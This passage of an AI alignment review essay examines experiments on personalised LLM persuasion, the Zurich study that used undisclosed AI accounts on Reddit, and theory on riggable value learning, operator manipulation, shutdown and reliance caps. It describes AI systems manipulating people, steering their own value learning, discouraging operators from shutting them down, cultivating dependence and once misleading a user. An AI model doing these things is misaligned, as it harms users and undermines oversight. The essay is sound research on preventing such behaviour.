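When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time (1.812/2.812).

But the human opponents in that comparison had no personal information, so the 81.2% combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant, but they disclosed a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the information, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which is not significant. Human opponents with the six facts did no better than those without.

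After the correction, the two studies no longer contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, and their interval includes a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The kind of data probably doesn't explain why the two estimates differ, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots more relevant information, including what participants already thought about the issue.

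The debate format might explain some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts. Choosing the right argument for a particular person may matter more when there is room for only one. Their participants also had to argue for an assigned side, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. They tended to move towards that side in every condition except when they debated a GPT-4 that had their personal information. Salvi and colleagues therefore partly measured how well an opponent could stop people from persuading themselves.

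### When the profile is wrong

A persuader can also be mistaken about the person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to readers' attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it used more of those attributes. One possible reason is that GPT-4 misjudged what people in each demographic group believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note that their experiment tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expect future experiments to find some benefit from personalisation.

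*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. If a correct profile gained a charity £1 per appeal and a wrong one lost it £2, the charity would benefit from using profiles only if more than two-thirds of them were correct.

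All these experiments assign the persuader someone to persuade. Knowledge about people can also help a persuader choose whom to target. It made a large difference for the simulated chatbots that gave harmful advice only to gullible users.

The conversations were also short, and a chatbot that remembers someone for months might gain influence in other ways. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which personalisation led users to see an AI more as a friend than as a tool. But such feelings don't always change what people do. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated to charity.

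Information about a person may currently be more useful for helping them than for persuading them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) reports that personalised models outperform others by 15% to 30% across one benchmark's tasks. That isn't directly comparable with a 5% gain in persuasion, but it is a reason to doubt that gains in helpfulness and persuasion rise together.

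### Reddit users who had not agreed to take part

People in a University of Zurich experiment did not know that they were taking part in research, unlike those in Moore, Hackenburg and Salvi's experiments. The Zurich experiment took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta.

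From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling the forum's members or moderators. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Some were based only on the post. For others, a language model first read the last 100 posts and comments by the post's author and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on earlier replies that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 candidates, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

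Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and those in the forum's own style 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human replies. The profiles therefore added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 478 posts. The large advantage over people is hard to interpret because the researchers had replied to 1,061 posts but left out more than half, which had since been deleted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in all and won 137 deltas, or about 8%.

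The accounts also made up life stories, which may have persuaded people when the arguments alone would not have. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complain that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments approved by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

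The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers even claimed in their instructions to the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

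Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one information scientist called the study among the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

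A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly provides data to researchers, but that these researchers had been "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't account for the profiles, which the researchers built by observing posts that anyone could read and then used to choose arguments. Someone who doesn't mind researchers studying her posts may still object if they use them to guess her ethnicity and change her mind.

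Members of ChangeMyView had in a sense agreed to be persuaded, since they had asked strangers to change their minds, but they hadn't agreed to be persuaded by software pretending to be a rape victim. The Zurich researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. But Moore and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues also concealed whether participants were talking to a person or an AI, and their participants had signed up for a study and learned the truth afterwards. The Zurich team could have recruited people on similar terms, although it would then have lost the natural setting it had chosen Reddit for.

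Consent helps determine whether researchers may run an experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants gave informed consent, yet about a fifth of the claims they heard were inaccurate. An honest argument from an undisclosed bot would have broken the forum's rules, but it could still have given members good reasons to change their minds.

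### A changed opinion is not always a changed value

A person who rates school uniforms more favorably after hearing an argument for them may have changed her beliefs or her values, or may only be answering politely. We can't tell which from her rating out of 100, nor could we tell from a delta or a donation.

Given the follow-up a month later, politeness is unlikely to explain all of Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Since factual claims were the best predictor of success, much of the change was probably in what people believed. But someone who hears 20 facts about costs and none about fairness may also start to give costs more weight.

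Moore and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to measuring a change in values, because it began with a survey of what each target wanted. Across both conditions, o3 won 66% of those games. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 12% of them, even if it had been given the target's values from the survey. Moore and colleagues suggest that persuaders were changing how much their targets cared about different things. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which seemed to be an attempt to reframe the target's values.

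However, the gap was nearly as large with values the researchers had assigned (49 percentage points) as with people's own values (54), so most of it probably has other causes, such as ties between proposals or invented details that the program would have ignored. Repeating the survey after the game would show more directly whether o3 had changed what people wanted.

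## Learning processes that the learner cannot steer

Researchers gave the persuaders in these experiments an outcome to aim for. A system that has to learn what people want and then satisfy them can acquire such a goal by itself, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that learn what people want while trying to satisfy them, and asked which of these systems gain by steering what they learn towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

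### A child, two parents and two careers

A child is deciding between banking and medicine. She will ask one parent which to choose, and that parent's answer will settle the matter. Success comes more easily in banking, so she will get a reward of 10 if she ends up with a banker's reward function and 1 if she ends up with a doctor's. She chooses to ask the parent whose answer will lead to the higher reward.

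Suppose she knows that her parents favour the same career but not which one, and thinks both careers equally likely. Whichever parent she asks, she has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" and an expected reward of 5.5. She can't gain by choosing one parent over the other, and she learns something that was already true before she asked.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, and that one parent's answer tells her nothing about the other's. Her chance of each career is still 50% whichever parent she chooses. But if her mother would say banker and her father doctor, her choice of parent decides her career, although she doesn't know this when she chooses.

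Finally, suppose she knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor. Asking her mother brings 10 and asking her father brings 1, so she asks her mother. She learns nothing from the conversation and has only chosen the values that are easiest to satisfy.

She would ask her mother even if doing so reduced her reward by 1 whichever career she ends up in. Asking her mother would then be worth 9 under a banker's reward function and 0 under a doctor's, while asking her father would be worth 10 and 1. Asking her father is better under both functions, but the child compares the 9 she would get as a banker with the 1 she would get as a doctor, so she still asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

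### Two tests for a learning process

We write h for the full record of what a learner has done and observed. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the record is complete.

We can draw this as a diagram of causes and effects. Arrows run from the learner's policy to its actions, from the actions to the record, and from the record to the reward function, so a path leads from the policy to the values the learner ends up with. The world also has an arrow to the record, because it determines what the learner observes. A designer can break the path by replacing the arrow from the record to the reward function with one from the world to the reward function. The record is then only evidence about the values and no longer helps determine them.

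A learning process is uninfluenceable if it fits this second diagram, which means that

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) · P(w | h).

Here w is a possible world. P(w | h) is how likely that world is given the record, and P(R | w) is how likely R is to be the right reward function in that world. The learner's actions can affect what it finds out about w, but they don't appear in P(R | w). If the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, and each has one right career.

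The formula can't describe parents who answer independently. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks her mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, so banking must be right in that world. But she could have asked her father instead and become certain of medicine. Medicine must then be right there too, and no assignment of one career to each world can satisfy both requirements.

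A weaker test looks only at averages. Let R̄(h) be the average of all the reward functions, each weighted by its probability after the record h. A learning process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) · R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. Independent parents pass this test, because asking either one gives half a banker's reward function and half a doctor's on average. Parents who are known to disagree fail it.

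Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone finding out a fixed fact can't expect the evidence to move her opinion in a particular direction on average. If she could, she should have moved it already. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a learner with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others that would make the learner do so.

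### Winning by losing at chess

A learning process can pass the weaker test and still be steered. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward is 1 when black wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

With or without the switch, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses the switch gets its reward by losing. If it normally wins half its games and can lose 99% of them on purpose, the switch raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99. The test doesn't detect this because it measures only how often each reward function comes up, not which side the agent is playing when it does.

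Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every record. The two processes therefore lead to the same behaviour, which makes the stronger test look less reassuring as well.

The construction for independent parents shows how this can happen. In the world where both parents would say "banker", the right reward function becomes one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which comes to 14.5. In the worlds where they disagree, it becomes half of each, or 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from her mother thinks these two cases equally likely, and they average exactly 10. But the negative weight on the doctor's reward function implies that a child whose parents both favour banking ought to want a medical career to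 go badly, which no one would say.

The theorem also applies to the chess player. If the "facts" about which reward is right were strange enough, an uninfluenceable learner would press the switch too. A designer therefore has to check both that the learner can't change the fact it is learning and that the fact is a sensible one.

### The envelope

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote an hour ago on a note in an envelope. The agent can't change what the note said, so this process is uninfluenceable. If the programmer instead refers to the note that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. The programmer could also refer to the note that would have been in the envelope in an hour if no one had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what that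 other note would have said.

Armstrong and colleagues turn the third instruction into a general method. The designer picks a default policy, and the learner tries to find out what the original learning process would have concluded if the learner had followed that policy. This conclusion depends only on the world. If the child's default is to ask her mother, she tries to find out what her mother would say. She may investigate this however she likes, but her father's opinion counts only as evidence of her mother's.

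They tried the method in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard learner adopts the first answer it gets, and keeps weighting banker and doctor equally if it asks neither parent. A counterfactual learner uses the answer the mother would give.

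| What the parents will say | Standard learner | Score by the values it adopted | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Known: both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
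| Unknown and independent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks over to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because only an answer it has heard can change its reward function. The second row is more worrying because the learner knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids hearing it, like a manager who doesn't consult the lawyers about a deal because he knows they would forbid it.

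The third row shows that the counterfactual learner still asks questions. It could expect 4.9 from taking the money straight away, but it passes the turn to the money and goes to the mother, because it gains slightly more from her answer than it loses by taking the extra steps. The method lets the learner ask but removes its reason to prefer one answer over another.

These results come from a tiny grid, and the learners knew the probability of every answer in advance. The mother's answer also counts as correct only because the researchers chose it. If the father's answer were correct, the standard learner would score 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual learner 2.25.

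### What someone has to settle in advance

Somebody must therefore decide which fact counts as the person's values before the learner starts work. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the learner can influence the modifications. Suppose the designers realise after a month that the father is the better judge. They can switch to him only if they built in a way to do so, and that may give the learner a reason to encourage or prevent the switch. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change, but they don't offer one.

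The designers also have to define the fact precisely. "What the mother would say" leaves open whether it counts if she is joking, or is repeating what the grandfather told her to say. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argues, there may be no fact of this kind before someone asks. (Values that change later raise a further problem.)

Even a well-chosen fact protects only the learner's conclusions about what someone values. A system that is certain from the start that a woman wants to smile as much as possible has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it also has a good reason to drug her to make her smile. The assistant that faked a GPU machine also had no motive to rig what it learned, but it still misled the user.

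### Whether a good statistician would rig the evidence

Some researchers think that only a badly designed learner would try to steer its own learning. In the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), which is about assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defends the usual Bayesian approach. In this approach, the designers specify how people's values affect what they say and do, and the AI updates its beliefs about those values from what it observes. The values are set before the AI first acts, so nothing it does can change them.

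Christiano argues that such an AI has no motive to manipulate what people say, even if its model of them is wrong. Suppose it can make someone say that she wants to die. If it realises that it caused her to say this, it won't treat her words as evidence of what she wants. If it doesn't realise, it won't expect its actions to affect what she says, so it has no reason to act in order to change her words. Christiano says he can't construct a Bayesian agent that falls between these two cases.

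Armstrong replies that he has not seen a decent version of this approach, and that most actual proposals for value learning break its assumptions. He is especially concerned about an AI that assumes people are perfectly rational. If someone orders a man at gunpoint to say he is happy, an AI with a sensible model of people concludes that he is lying, but one that assumes he is perfectly rational concludes that he enjoys being threatened.

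Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, tests the worry with a numerical example. An AI starts out 40% sure that a person likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't. The AI believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just had heroin. Giving her the drug without asking has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and her answer afterwards would be no more informative than her answer beforehand. The AI does better to ask first and give her heroin only if she says she likes it, which has an expected value of 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1.

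This AI is badly wrong about addiction. It assigns a 56% chance that she would still say she dislikes heroin after taking it. But because it doesn't expect the drug to change her answer, it has no incentive to force the drug on her.

Armstrong's answer is to give the AI accurate predictions of a woman's behavior and a wrong explanation of them. The AI correctly predicts that she would ask for more heroin after a forced dose. Since it assumes that she is rational, it concludes that she has always had a conditional preference for heroin, which applies when someone has forced her to take it. It hasn't rigged any evidence, and it forces the drug on her because it expects her to like the result. The same ambiguity arose when Armstrong and Mindermann let a learner override people.

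Christiano seems to be right that a Bayesian learner trying to discover fixed values won't rig its evidence. But this doesn't protect people from a learner with the wrong theory of how words and choices relate to values, and Christiano agrees that specifying the right one is very difficult. Better predictions won't always correct the theory. If an AI saw many people ask for heroin after a first dose, it would have to revise Taylor's model, and it could conclude either that heroin changes people or that people like it once they have been forced to take it.

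### An agent that scrambles a request and decodes it

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an assistance game in which the agent has a different reason to manipulate its operator. The operator is equally likely to want each of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and tells the agent which one she wants. If the agent manipulates her first, she instead names the next number up, or 0 if she wants 2.

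An agent that is confident of this can manipulate her, subtract one from whatever she says and still do what she wants. In their model this scores more than the ⅔ it would get from the honest policy of leaving her alone and obeying her, so the agent manipulates her. But if she reacts to the manipulation differently from how the agent expects, it misreads her request and scores −⅔, which is worse than the 0 from switching it off. The honest policy scores ⅔ however she would have reacted to manipulation.

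The operator's values never change, and the agent doesn't try to learn anything false about them. It influences the answers it gets because it expects to be able to undo the distortion. A learning process can therefore be uninfluenceable while the learner still has a reason to interfere with what people say. The example also gives a practical argument for honesty, because an undistorted request is useful even to an agent with a poor model of the person making it.

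Designers can try to remove the incentive by having the agent plan as if its actions had no effect on the instruction it receives. Carey and Everitt show that this can fail too. In another of their examples, manipulation brings the agent reward unrelated to the instruction, so it manipulates its operator anyway. As a side effect, she may no longer ask it to shut down when she should, and she ends up with −¼ on average.

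Their own proposal has three conditions. The agent must shut down when told to, must make sure the person tells it to whenever letting it continue would be worse for her, and must never make shutting it down harmful. These conditions rule out threats and lies meant to prevent a shutdown, without requiring a definition of manipulation. But they still allow some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall. The second and third conditions also depend on what is good for the person, and designers who knew exactly what that was would have much less need for her instructions.

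### Whether anyone can define manipulation

A simple ban on manipulation would need a definition of manipulation that doesn't already depend on knowing people's values. Such a definition is hard to find because explaining something well involves much of what a manipulator does. Good teachers simplify, leave things out and stress whatever will help the class follow, and propagandists use the same techniques. Banning false statements isn't enough, since true statements can mislead people if they are presented in a certain order. If we defined explanation as leaving people with a better understanding, an AI rewarded for producing that understanding would still be aiming at a particular state of mind.

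Designers could instead forbid large effects on people, good or bad. One objection is that any action is disastrous by some possible standard, such as one by which only preventing that action matters. This objection is too strong, because it would also imply that no action is friendly, and a designer needs to consider only reasonable standards. But deciding which standards are reasonable requires some knowledge of what people value.

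Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that manipulation has a precise definition that would be useful for aligning AI. He thinks our idea of it depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's wants have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and don't look for what caused Bob to want it. But every want has causes, and the better an AI can predict how people respond to their surroundings, the less this picture will match its understanding of them. The AI might then count its own influence as advice, as ambitious people do. Byrnes gives the example of the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title avoids the word "manipulate".

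Byrnes reviews several proposed definitions. One compares what a person wants now with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even a plain fact can change what people want. Another compares what she wants now with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. He finds this one more promising but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

A third proposal, the closest to the unriggable learner, is an AI that gives people relevant information and has no stake in what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it for an AI whose job is to explain difficult discoveries about AI safety, because an AI that doesn't care what its listeners end up believing will explain things badly, and their beliefs affect what they want. This objection is weaker against a system that only has to learn someone's preferences,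 since it can often just ask. But Saracay and colleagues' shoppers needed explanations before they could answer some questions, so learning preferences sometimes requires explaining too.

Several commenters think Byrnes concedes too much. One defines deception, without mentioning free will, as spreading falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give another person false beliefs, which that person then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver. This definition would cover Bob's lie about the button, but not brainwashing that changes what people want and leaves their beliefs accurate.

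Another commenter points to clear cases, such as people who agree to be influenced by a therapist or life coach. Someone replies that some of these people later feel manipulated. People who consent beforehand are predicting how the influence will turn out, and they can be wrong.

A third suggestion is for people to tell an AI not to do anything they themselves would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. The commenter who proposes this expects it to work adequately if the AI is trying to follow instructions. The main objection is that an AI with some other goal could look for methods people wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or steer the conversation so that they never ask. Byrnes adds that people's judgement of what is acceptable can shift gradually, and that an AI could help shift it.

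## Limits on how far an AI may change people

An AI can help shape the values people later use to judge it. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the AI from influencing its own conclusions about a person. Researchers have therefore proposed limits on how far an AI may change people. Some would make it much harder for the AI to learn what people want, while others would hardly affect learning.

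### Two versions of Bob

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose values can change and an AI that can change them. In the usual model of an AI's task, one reward function scores everything that happens. In this model, the person is always in one of several cognitive states, which include beliefs and moods as well as values. Each state has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently in different states. The AI's actions affect both the world and the person's next cognitive state.

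In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, an AI can show him some or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a round without them turns him back. The original Bob scores each showing at −100 and wants the AI never to do it, even if he becomes a believer. The converted Bob scores each showing at 100 and wants the AI to continue, even if he stops believing.

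Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten rounds. The ten rounds total −1,000 by the original Bob's values and 1,000 by the converted Bob's. If we score each round by the values Bob has at the time, the first scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. No course of action is best by both sets of values, so the designer has to decide which set counts.

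Most people would side with the original Bob. But the numbers could be the same for a child who hates piano lessons at first and loves them later, and many parents would side with the older child. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may depend on facts the model leaves out.

### Whose values count

They compare eight rules for making the choice. The table applies each rule to a Bob who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

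| Whose values the AI serves | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three rounds | Rewards moving people towards values that are easy to satisfy |
| Those he ends up with | Converts him, even if there is only one round | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Those he starts with | Leaves him alone | Would keep a Bob who starts as a believer that way |
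| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him to better values |
| Those he has at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Permits quick harms, such as clickbait |
| Those of the version a designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose the version |
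| Those of every version, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

This choice is implicit in current training methods. A recommender that maximises clicks over many weeks serves the values people have at each moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of its replies comes close to serving the values people end up with, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

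Having an AI serve the values someone starts with is less safe than it looks. The AI gains nothing directly from changing those values, but it may change them anyway. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. An AI that serves the values Derek would have had without the AI's influence does the same, since he would have kept his ambition.

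Designers can also shorten the AI's horizon, the number of steps ahead over which training counts rewards. An AI with a short horizon can't learn manipulation that takes longer than that, and has less time to gain from any change it causes. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the AI can't reverse a change to a person, and her average reward per round is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that serves her values at each moment will make the change once its horizon is long enough. For example, if the change loses 1,000 points once and then brings one extra point per round, the AI will make it only if it looks more than about 1,000 rounds ahead.

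A horizon can also be too short. Clickbait raises engagement at first but lowers readers' trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is that every version of the person must do at least as well as if the AI had done nothing:

E[score of the AI's policy by θ] ≥ E[score of doing nothing by θ], for every version θ.

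Under this rule, an AI may still change someone if every version of her is content with the result. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one where no version could be made better off without making another worse off. Converting Bob breaks the rule because the original Bob would lose 1,000 points.

The rule can also stop an AI from learning about a person. Suppose a question takes up time worth 1 to every version of a woman, and the answer lets the AI give her help worth 5. Every version gains 4, so the AI may ask. But if she could become someone who has no use for the help, that version would lose 1 and could veto the question, however much the others would gain. The AI also has to know every version she could become before it acts, even though it may be asking to find that out. Carroll and colleagues assume that it already knows this, and argue that the difficulty would remain even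 with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. This is slightly unfair, since the rule does pick something better whenever every version would accept it. The paper's alternative is to let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should not set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, should leave her with a life she endorses looking back, should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The fifth limit is a budget for influence:

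Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ m for every t.

Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the values a person can be expected to have with the AI and those she would have had under some baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or a human tutor if the AI is a teacher. B is the limit on the sum of these distances, and m is the limit on each one.

As written, the formula has some odd consequences. It counts a lasting change again in every round, so if an AI moves someone's values by 1 unit and the values stay there, a budget of 10 is gone after ten rounds. The formula also compares averages, so an AI that is equally likely to push a person's values in either of two opposite directions uses none of the budget. The paper presents its mathematics as a sketch and leaves open the size of the budget, the baseline and how to measure distance.

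Asking whether people endorse a change in hindsight has the same weakness as serving the values they end up with. The converted Bob would endorse his conversion, so the budget would have to prevent it. But according to the paper, asking people about their preferences helps to form them, so a long questionnaire could use up some of the same budget. The limit on false beliefs would restrict a learner less. It would rule out the assistant's fake GPU machine but still allow a choice that the assistant openly labels as hypothetical.

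### An adviser that can only talk

An influence budget works only if someone can keep the AI's influence within bounds, but that influence can grow as people use the AI. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. People can come to depend on such an AI even though they are free to ignore it. Someone who finds its driving directions reliable may stop checking them, and a year later she may be unable to find the way herself.

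Oberman writes ε for her reliance, the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t).

δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message builds it up. A plain answer has an η of 0. A flattering or engaging message has a higher η, but the message's effect shrinks as ε approaches 1, because the person has less independence left to lose.

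The adviser tries to maximise approval. Users approve of a plain answer slightly more than of a message that cultivates reliance, but they approve more of everything once they rely on the adviser. In Oberman's example, a message that cultivates reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, and reliance doesn't fade during a session.

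In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round produces gains in the other 14. These gains add up to 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message, so the best strategy is always to answer plainly. With a sixteenth round, the total gain is 0.102, and the adviser cultivates.

In 16 rounds, the adviser would send only one cultivating message, and reliance would reach 1%. The danger lies in longer relationships. If the sessions never ended, the first cultivating message would be worth 0.19, and the adviser would keep cultivating until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. If each round counted 0.99 times as much as the one before, it would continue until the user did so about 90% of the time.

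Oberman measures the user's loss by how much she can still guarantee herself, whatever the adviser says. Suppose she does a difficult task worth 1 per round when left alone, and the adviser steers her towards an easy alternative worth nothing. At 47% reliance, she can guarantee only 0.53 per round. An adviser might recommend exactly what she would have done anyway, in which case she would lose nothing in practice. But she still couldn't guarantee more than 0.53, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task.

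### Certificates, caps and resets

A regulator might check before release that no message can change a user's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance. Every message passes this check at every stage, because the limit follows from the definition of reliance. A certificate that reliance is 0 on the first day will be correct, but it gives no information about reliance on the hundredth day. Oberman proves that no such certificate can usefully bound the loss unless it accounts for how far ahead the adviser plans.

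An enforced cap works better because the conversation can't change it. If reliance can never exceed 5%, the user in the example can always guarantee 0.95 per round. For other situations, Oberman's bound on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With a γ of 0.95, a 5% cap gives a bound of 20, which is all the value there was to lose, and a 1% cap gives a bound of 4. The general guarantee is therefore weak unless the cap is very tight or the horizon is short.

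A cap also can't undo harm. Suppose an adviser gives the same bad advice every round, and following it once leaves someone permanently in a bad situation. With reliance fixed at 5%, more than half of its users would be in that situation after 14 rounds.

Resets work by ending the relationship before building up the user's reliance becomes worthwhile for the adviser. In the example, resetting reliance to 0 every 15 rounds removes the adviser's reason to build it up. Oberman describes the reset as wiping the memory, but wiping an assistant's memory doesn't change its user's habits. If she comes back as trusting as before, she can still lose a lot within one session.

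A cap on reliance may help a learner that watches what people do, because someone who follows advice reveals what the adviser recommended, not what she would have chosen. If she follows advice in 47% of rounds, a learner that needs to see 14 of her own choices has to watch about 27 rounds. At 5%, it has to watch about 15. A reset, by contrast, can set learning back if it also erases what the assistant has learned about her. An assistant that needs 14 rounds of experiments and forgets everything after 15 has only one round to use the results.

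A designer might instead limit how often an AI may change a person's surroundings. Suppose it may alter only 5% of rounds (the figures are illustrative, not from Oberman). The 14 experiments in which a learner found the values of 16 states would then take about 280 rounds. At one round a day, that is about nine months instead of two weeks. The learner can still finish if the person's values stay the same for that long.

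The same limit can prevent some kinds of steering. If the AI may show Bob conspiracy theories only once every 20 rounds, he changes back each time, and every showing scores −100 by the values he has at that moment, so the AI has no reason to start. But if it can save up unused showings and use them in 14 consecutive rounds, they score −100 + 13 × 100 = 1,200, and the AI again has a reason to convert him. The rule therefore has to spread the changes out, which hinders a learner very little. It would not protect people from changes that last after a single exposure, such as an addiction.

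Oberman's model doesn't account for changes in what people want, or for people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. It also assumes that reliance on the adviser raises approval. A cap would limit good influence as well as bad, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore skills that people lose through disuse. The people in any institution that enforced a cap might also rely on the adviser.

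### Removing the motive

A different approach is to leave the AI's power alone and remove its reason to misuse that power. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose.

They score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action. In a causal diagram, this removes every path from the action to the reward that passes through the delicate part. Uninfluenceable learning is a special case in which the delicate part is the process that determines what the AI should value.

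In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects the 10. If his position is treated as delicate, the agent scores its plans as though he were still on the path, so pushing him in gains nothing and it takes the long way. But if he falls in by accident, the agent detects that the path is clear and takes the short way. It leaves him in the river because the method removes its incentive to push him without giving it any incentive to help him.

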